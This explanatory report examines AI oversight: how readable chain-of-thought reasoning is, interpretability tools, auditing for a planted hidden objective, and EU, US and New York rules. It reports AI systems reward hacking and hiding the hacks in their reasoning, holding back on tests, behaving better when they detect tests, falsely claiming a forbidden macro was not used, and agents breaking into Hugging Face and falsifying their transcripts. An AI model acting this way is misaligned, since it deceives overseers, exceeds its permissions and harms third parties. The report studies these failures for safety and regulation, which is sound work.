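| Obeys instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys instructions about its reasoning (UK institute) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics without written reasoning (UK institute) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The real increase may be smaller than the measured jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The institute also had limited time and did not test whether Astra could get past a monitor. The institute found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear, though people could generally follow it.

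Astra was easier to monitor than Sol when the monitor saw only the model's actions and answers. Part of this improvement was real, since Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them, but in one test Astra scored better only because it hid its misconduct more clumsily. Monitors that could see everything still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has seen such a change. It found that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning.

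### Why better models need to write less

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November 2026, looks for causes. It examines two warning signs instead of monitorability itself: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes.

The first sign grows worse as models get better at predicting text. Developers measure this ability with perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity could do more without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence of this relationship and calls for every leading developer to publish its figures.

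Lowering perplexity is one of the main ways developers improve their models, so a developer with no wish to hide anything could still end up with a model that writes out less of its reasoning.

Some changes in a model's architecture have the same effect. draganover cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing each token and so does more reasoning without words. OpenAI is confident that architecture does not explain why Astra controls its reasoning so much better than earlier models. But looping is more likely to have affected Astra's ability to work without written reasoning, and OpenAI's claim does not address how much it contributed to that.

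Controllability seems to depend more on later training. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase it. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and in September OpenAI was still investigating why. The reassuring December 2025 result therefore looks less secure, though it was about monitorability itself and the newer result is about a warning sign. OpenAI concluded from the November study that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

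Developers can also make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring by grading it directly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run that did this. The model sometimes reward hacked, meaning it exploited a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Its reasoning failed to mention 11.2% of these hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run that didn't grade the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

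Developers can grade a model's reasoning by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had done this with some earlier models, and concluded that it had probably done little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely agreed, saying that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning.

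### How much does the decline matter?

Hardly anyone disputes that Astra's reasoning reveals less. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote three days after its release that the company can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning (*An Alien Mind*, 2026). Constantin points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that Pachocki helped write the 2025 paper that called the opportunity to read models' reasoning fragile. People disagree about whether the other safeguards make up for the loss.

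OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model to be better behaved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra could have received fewer flags because it misbehaves less or because it is harder to monitor, so the flag count alone doesn't establish that it behaves better. OpenAI also has other evidence, including tests that check directly whether a model oversteps its permissions.

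OpenAI's monitors cover a model's actions as well as what it writes before acting. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in secret, purpose-built monitors that covered both detected nearly all of it. The company's everyday monitoring system was less reliable and sometimes did not rate the sabotage as urgent enough to alert the security team.

Another reassurance is that Astra seems unable to conceal long reasoning. When a task was too hard for it to do without writing, the monitor could find the relevant work in the text. But this protection covers fewer tasks as models learn to do harder ones without writing. If the UK institute's estimate is right, the range of mathematics problems outside this protection, measured by how long they take a person, grew more than eightfold between Sol and Astra.

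For a regulator, the loss matters most when actions look the same whatever the reason behind them. Logs would show a deleted database, but if a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, its answers alone may not show whether it lacked the skill or held back. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company probably could not catch it reliably. When Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in Mythos 5.1, it too relied on what the model had written. A regulator that bases approval on such tests therefore has a problem, even if nobody has shown that a model has passed one by holding back.

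The loss matters much less for the bank's neural network, which never wrote out its reasoning in the first place.

Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that developers should not make their systems more capable in ways that weaken oversight. OpenAI accepts part of this. It expects that if the next generations bring similar declines, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond a certain limit unless it finds another way to show that its models behave well, possibly by reading their internal activity. But it has not said what the limit is, so outsiders cannot check whether it has kept the promise. The EU's code of practice does, however, call for developers to report on monitorability.

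### Company secrecy is a separate trend

How much a company publishes about a model doesn't show how easy the model is to understand. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it.

AI companies' transparency scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the highest scores among ten companies in the first edition, in 2023, ranged from 47 to 54 out of 100. The eight companies scored in both 2023 and 2024 all improved, by 19 points on average, though one gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average had fallen significantly, to 40, by December 2025.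 Disclosure was especially poor on training data and environmental impact.

Part of the decline may come from changes to the index. In 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* made several indicators harder to satisfy and added new ones. It also scored 13 companies, four of them, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. The average score of 40 is good evidence that companies disclose little, but weaker evidence of how much disclosure has fallen.

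The scores rose in 2024 even though models did not become simpler. Companies answered more questions once researchers asked them and published the scores, which suggests that much of this opacity comes from companies' unwillingness to disclose information.

Secrecy also limits who can use a model's written reasoning. By late 2025, Anthropic and Google were giving customers of their newest models only a summary of the reasoning, so Guan and colleagues had to leave those models out of their comparison. When the UK institute tested Astra through the ordinary customer interface, up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could read Astra's full reasoning for two days of a three-day test and had not been able to read Sol's at all. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's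 test data and its scoring code, but outsiders can't use them to score a model's reasoning without access to that reasoning.

### What developers could do differently

Models need to write less as they improve, and the opacity this causes is the hardest kind to avoid. Developers did not intend it and can't easily prevent it without giving up some of the improvement, but they have some control over how far it goes. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons at length can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model costs more to run and may be slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The comparison covered mathematics, science and programming, and OpenAI trained each model only once, so the size of the tax in other work is uncertain.

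Additional training may also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning gives more information about its answer. The method avoids training the model against a monitor, since that could teach the model to fool the monitor. It improved monitorability in all three test models, whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons. Nobody has yet shown that it would restore what Astra lost.

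Other kinds of opacity are more clearly the developer's choice. A company decides whether to grade its models' reasoning, adopt a design that does more thinking without words, or let an outside evaluator read the full text. OpenAI, for example, has no plans to sell a version of Astra with the written reasoning switched off.

Some of these choices would put a developer at a disadvantage if it made them alone. A developer that accepted the monitorability tax would be selling a slower or more expensive model than its rivals, and Pachocki has warned of a race towards models that nobody can monitor. A common rule would make rivals share the burden.

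## Can interpretability give regulators something they can use?

As models write down less of their reasoning, overseers will depend more on interpretability, which examines a model's internal computation. Researchers have used it to find several problems that a model's answers and written reasoning did not reveal. But they can't yet use it to show that a model has no such problems, which is often what a regulator deciding whether to allow a release would most want to know.

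### How researchers read a model's internal activity

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Activations contain information the model has computed so far, such as the language of the text or the user's likely occupation. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record them, but people can't understand the raw numbers by reading them.

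The simplest tool for interpreting a model's activations is a probe. To build a probe for lying, researchers record the activations while the model makes statements they know to be true and others they know to be false, then train a small classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier scores each new activation, and it takes so little compute that a developer can apply it to everything the model does. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes probes that detect reward hacking as it happens.

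A probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect, and *LatentQA* points out that its output is typically a single number or word. Its accuracy also depends on its training examples. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues built were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of lie and much worse on new ones. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that a probe can show that a model's activations contain some piece of information without showing that the model uses it.

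A sparse autoencoder lets researchers find concepts in a model without deciding in advance which ones to look for. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, because a model learns more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a huge dictionary. Because it can use only a few entries at a time, many of them end up each matching one recognisable concept, called a feature. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, mentions one feature for hesitating and another for kinds of music that express discontent.

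Anthropic has found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Nobody could label that many by hand, so researchers use other AI models to do it, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes. Researchers can also strengthen a feature to see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

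But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most 3%. A feature can also fail to respond to some examples of the concept it represents. Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. They expected detectors built from features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes do, but they generally didn't.

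Features show what a model represents but not how it gets from a question to an answer, which is the aim of circuit tracing. When someone asks a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates one for Austin. To check a step like this, researchers interfere with it. In a method called activation patching, they might run the model on the Dallas question and on the same question about Oakland, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and calculate

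effect = (score for "Austin" after the copy) − (score for "Austin" before it).

Suppose the model gives Austin a probability of 1% on the Oakland question, and the copy raises it to 60%. The effect is 59 percentage points, which suggests that the component carries the information about Texas.

But the result can depend on the researchers' choices. Lan and colleagues note that changing the second question or the way the answer is scored can change which components seem to matter, and that several circuits may match the same behaviour equally well. Tracing circuits also takes a lot of work. By 2025 researchers had found only a small number by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, add that many of these studies explain only the next token, whereas people use models to write long answers.

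The newest tools put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that Anthropic has used to audit models before releasing them. It consists of two networks, both made from copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains the reason for the second network, which is that nobody knows what an activation encodes and so nobody can check a description directly. Training instead rewards descriptions from which the second network can rebuild the activation accurately:

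score = 1 − (rebuilding error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation).

Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. Anthropic's tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Descriptions in words can express things that no fixed dictionary contains, but the training does not require them to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. The descriptions were more reliable on themes than on details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Researchers can catch that mistake by reading the passage, but they have no such check on a claim about what the model was thinking. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that the tool may invent the thoughts an overseer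 is trying to monitor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens, and they confirm important claims by other methods. Those methods are improving too. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report early results from a better version of the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

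### Can auditors find a problem that someone planted?

Nobody knows for certain what a real model is hiding, so researchers who want to test auditors have to train a model to hide something specific. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Anthropic first trained Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring answers lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Anthropic then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. Haiku also acted on biases outside the 47, so it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models.

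Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, as Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. Some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools, according to Amodei. But they could also search the training data, which contained the fictional study, so the exercise is better evidence for giving auditors access than for any particular tool.

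A later version of the exercise, with AI agents as the auditors, supports the same conclusion. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the suspect model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left those documents out. The autoencoder may have been mainly an indirect way to search for incriminating text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with their description tool. Their auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original exercise. It questioned the suspect model, formed hypotheses and tested them without human help. Agents that could only talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations were able to find the objective without seeing any training data. Typically, an agent asked for something like a recipe, noticed the chocolate in the reply, then found a description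 of it as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

This matters for outside auditors, who are unlikely to get a developer's full training data. But an audit can easily go wrong. The tool worked when it read a layer just before the middle of the network. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, its output mentioned particular biases but not the reward model that linked them. The tool also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual biases. Agents with all the training data did worse than those with only the early part, because they assumed the fault came from later training and looked there first. The early part contained a fictional study that explained the hidden objective, and a real hidden objective probably won't come with such a document.

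Even so, AI auditors could make inspection much cheaper. They can repeat an audit on each new version of a model, which is useful when a developer introduces three versions in five months. The description tool is harder to supply because someone with access to the model's weights has to train two more large networks for each model.

Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes a more general assistant. His organisation, Transluce, wants to train an AI system on many experiments with a given model. An auditor could then ask the system in plain English whether the model underperforms on purpose or has an objective it would deny. Steinhardt wants the assistant to turn each question into a test and produce the data, so that the auditor has some grounds for believing the answer. As of July 2026 this was a plan, and Transluce was still recruiting people to work on it.

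### What the tools have found in real models

Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers at Anthropic responded by identifying a pattern in its activations linked to evaluation awareness and subtracting it while the model worked. One way to find such a pattern is to record the activations for a prompt that mentions testing and subtract those for a matching prompt that doesn't. With the pattern partly suppressed, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%, according to Nanda.

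The result showed that the 0% was misleading. The 8% doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the tests were designed to bring out bad behaviour and subtracting the pattern may have changed more than the model's awareness. A regulator could ask for the same kind of rerun alongside a developer's ordinary results and compare the two rates without understanding the model.

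Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their description tool to look for suspicion of being tested that Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down. For each transcript, they read the descriptions at 50 randomly chosen tokens and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. They counted 4% of ordinary coding conversations and treated that rate as background noise. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. When they made prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same.

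The method can therefore show a developer which tests are unconvincing, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model suspected that they were tests. It can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's written output did, partly because the 50 tokens covered so little of each long answer.

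The most convincing findings are those that people can confirm without the tool. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that, well before it replied, the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to suspect the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. A regulator could accept this explanation without trusting the tool, because anyone could read the faulty examples.

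A claim about a model's intentions is harder to confirm. Anthropic once told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a programming task without using macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The interpretability tool's descriptions suggested that the model meant this line to mislead the grader, although it had not written that it intended to. Anyone who reads the program can see the macro and the false statement, but the evidence for the motive comes only from the tool.

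Researchers can partly test such a claim by editing the description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when asked for an odd one, because its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. It never mentioned the formula. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The same technique worked only about half the time when researchers used it to replace a rabbit with a mouse in a rhyme the model was planning.

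Almost all of these results come from Anthropic's study of its own models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the outside investigators had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the investigators' 91-page report doesn't contain the word "activation" or "interpretability". The transcripts were imperfect evidence. The agents had researched how to falsify them, and about 7% of those the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. Better access alone might not have solved this, because Nanda's team had written in December 2025 that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with long chains of thought and with models that act on their own.

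### Why a clean result is not a certificate

A regulator could already use some of these findings as a reason to delay a model, but not their absence as a reason to approve one. Orgad and colleagues say a central problem for regulation is whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. They call this problem "largely unsolved", even for models that anyone can download.

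An auditor can show that a problem exists with one confirmed example, but showing that none exists requires knowing how much the search covered. In a drug trial, researchers can use the number of patients to calculate how rare a harm they could have missed. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder might cover 3% of the model's concepts or 30%, and a description tool that scores 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation in the activations unexplained. The unexplained variation could be unimportant, or it could contain the problem.

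A clean result is still some evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose that 100 models in 1,000 have one, and that an audit finds three-quarters of them and never raises a false alarm. The audit will pass 925 models, 25 of which have a hidden objective, so a model that passes has a 2.7% chance of having one, down from 10%. For some uses that would be good enough. But the figure of three-quarters would have to come from tests on models with planted objectives, and real ones may be much harder to find. The figure would be even less reliable if a developer trained its models to pass the audit.

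Regulators also have to ask whether a simpler method would do as well. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which changing the prompt or training the model further often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. They want researchers to compare their methods with such alternatives, not just with one another. They would judge a method's value to regulators by whether it makes new kinds of oversight feasible, or makes monitoring cheaper than a blunt measure such as pausing a model's use. The results also have to make sense to non-experts. An auditor needs a summary of the whole system and has little use for a picture of one neuron.

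Interpretability researchers have had little reason to produce something regulators can use, since journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without asking whether anyone can use them. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability practical, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not practical enough.

### How could an outsider check an interpretability claim?

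Even experts can disagree about what they have found inside a network. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare the results directly. A regulator who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt its explanation.

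Lan and colleagues suggest some basic checks. Researchers should run their method on a network with scrambled weights, where there is nothing meaningful to find. If the method still produces a plausible explanation, its explanation for the real network is suspect. They should also test their claims on examples they didn't pick themselves, report the cases where the explanation fails, and disable the part of the network they think is responsible for a behaviour to see whether the behaviour changes. A regulator could require these checks without knowing how the model works, much as the FDA requires a comparison group without knowing how a drug works.

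They also propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and failed attempts that currently get lost in forum threads and private messages. The most useful checks would become guidelines for professional auditors. The platform would also record which earlier results each claim depends on, so that auditors could see which claims were in doubt if an early result turned out to be wrong. The GRADE framework, which doctors use to rate the strength of clinical evidence, is a partial precedent.

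The proposal depends on researchers volunteering their time. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they don't want anyone to rely on such a system until people have tested it in practice. The proposal also can't help much with frontier models while only their developers can examine the internals. For example, Anthropic can easily run a test that scrambles Claude's weights, but nobody else can.

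### Have researchers given up on full understanding?

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years, a kind of medical scan for AI would be able to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Neither goal requires a complete account of how a model works, but he expected to reach both by mapping features and circuits in ever greater detail. He worried that extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

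Google DeepMind's team became less hopeful about that route. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a post about a podcast from September 2025, quotes Nanda as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way for interpretability to provide the robust guarantees that some people want. Wiblin, the podcast's host, summarized Nanda as believing that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Nanda and his colleagues were slightly more cautious when they announced their change of direction that December. They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, but that more time and investment might achieve it.

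One commenter on the announcement objected to the change, arguing that the most important discoveries tend to come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for. If so, asking researchers to show practical results within a few years could prevent the breakthrough that regulators need most.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misconduct they don't write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. One reason is that models' written reasoning may reveal less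 as they improve. Another is the need to find out why Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Lindsey does not call full understanding impossible. In one respect, the change brings the team closer to Amodei's 2027 goal of detecting problems. But it also means that neither company's team now puts most of its effort into the kind of understanding that might support a guarantee. Others still did at the end of 2025. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people were working full-time on such understanding (under *Reverse engineering*) and 30 to 60 on practical interpretability.

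Some researchers think the ambitious route has become more promising. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in a post that networks may be less tangled than they look. He re-examined an early image-recognition model with a neuron that responded to both cars and cats, which had seemed to show that single neurons make no sense. He now believes it responds to a V shape found in both. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises further evidence from Goodfire on language models. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model made its predictions only 2.9% worse, and most neurons seemed to do a single identifiable job. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs.

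*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that other experts were unimpressed by Cammarata's post. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. That number can only be a rough guess, since there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding.

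The same difficulty affects Amodei's 2027 goal. With 2027 about to begin, researchers can list problems they have detected, but they don't know what share of all problems these represent. It is easier to judge whether the tools work "reliably". A tool is not yet reliable if it misses a planted objective when it reads the wrong layer, or misses suspicion stated openly in a model's output.

In 2025 Amodei advised governments not to require scans of this kind, because it was unclear what a law should require of companies. He preferred requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before a release. The case for waiting is weaker now because a law could name specific procedures, such as repeating safety tests with evaluation awareness suppressed, although nobody can yet say what result should count as a pass.

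AI researchers more broadly were doubtful in late 2023, when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% of those who answered thought this more likely than not. Three years later, Anthropic can produce reasons in plain English but can't reliably tell which are true.

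## Have rules made AI developers more open to inspection?

An American lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons, or explain how to get them, even if a neural network made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, imposed this duty decades before lenders used neural networks. Newer laws require much more of companies that develop frontier models, but regulators have had the power to enforce most of these laws for less than a year.

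### Reasons for a single refusal

Some lenders use models so complex that they can't identify why the model refused a particular person. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, says these lenders must still give specific reasons, so in effect they cannot use such models to refuse people. It also warns that tools for explaining a model's decisions only approximate the model, and that lenders using them must be able to check the approximation.

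In a second circular in 2023, the bureau added that lenders could not simply tick the nearest reason on its sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 guidance documents. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons, with or without either circular. But lenders now have less guidance on how specific to be, and less reason to expect the bureau to press them.

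The reasons are also not very detailed. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant. That may help someone find a mistake in their credit file, but it won't show whether the lender's model refuses women too often.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice set a more demanding standard under data protection law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. It would not be enough to hand over the formula, which few people could understand, or to describe every step. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would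 have changed the result might be enough.

A company can produce that kind of explanation by running the case again with different data. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. Cofone and Strandburg wanted that decision taken away from companies.

### Hiring tools in New York City

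New York City tried to make companies publish statistics rather than explain individual decisions. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates. An independent auditor must test each tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so it would allow an employer to publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

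Calculating this ratio doesn't require understanding how a tool works, so opacity is no obstacle. Yet few employers published anything. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit results from 18, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The students could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer judges whether the law covers its tool. It covers a tool only if the tool largely determines the decision, for example by outweighing every other factor. An employer that publishes nothing may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may not use one at all. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them, much as drug companies left unfavourable antidepressant trials unpublished.

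In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that appeared to be breaking the law. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Candidates can't easily complain about a tool if nobody has told them that the employer used one. The fine for a first violation is at most $500.

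### What developers must tell the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest reporting duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks and protect the weights. They must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

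A code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, though the Commission has promised signatories more trust and will focus its checks on whether they follow the code. Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks, the tests used to assess them and the safeguards. Constantin notes that the report covers monitorability, which researchers had asked developers to report voluntarily in 2025, so OpenAI's disclosures about Astra's reasoning are partly a regulatory matter in Europe. But the full filing is confidential, so outside researchers can't check it.

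The developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to fix a problem, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report. It can also have a model withdrawn. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

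So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, each titled "Simple request for information". *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that they were not simple to answer. By October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was describing the escapes of research models as the first real test of the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about those incidents.

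Less has happened with ordinary systems that make decisions about people. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess borrowers or job applicants, until 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be its point of contact.

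Europe can now ask a developer about a frontier model's chain of thought, but the special rules for a bank's neural network are still a year away. This order makes more sense as a response to the size of the possible harm. If opacity were a regulator's main problem, we would expect the rules for the bank's model to come first, since that model is much easier to check.

### One break-in under several laws

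The new reporting rules were tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the legal research institute LawAI, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and some 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but it is less clear that the AI Act required it to.

The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for finished products and didn't adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models. Of these harms, only harm to property might fit the Hugging Face break-in, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's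 guidelines and the code of practice extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts.

It is also uncertain which models the duty covers. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI had not intended to release the model that did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the unreleased model's actions. If a future incident involves only unreleased models, a developer could argue that it has nothing to report.

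Developers may already be reading the duty narrowly. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a June incident in which its agents broke into an Australian government health portal. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. OpenAI could still have reported that incident at about the same time as the post or later.

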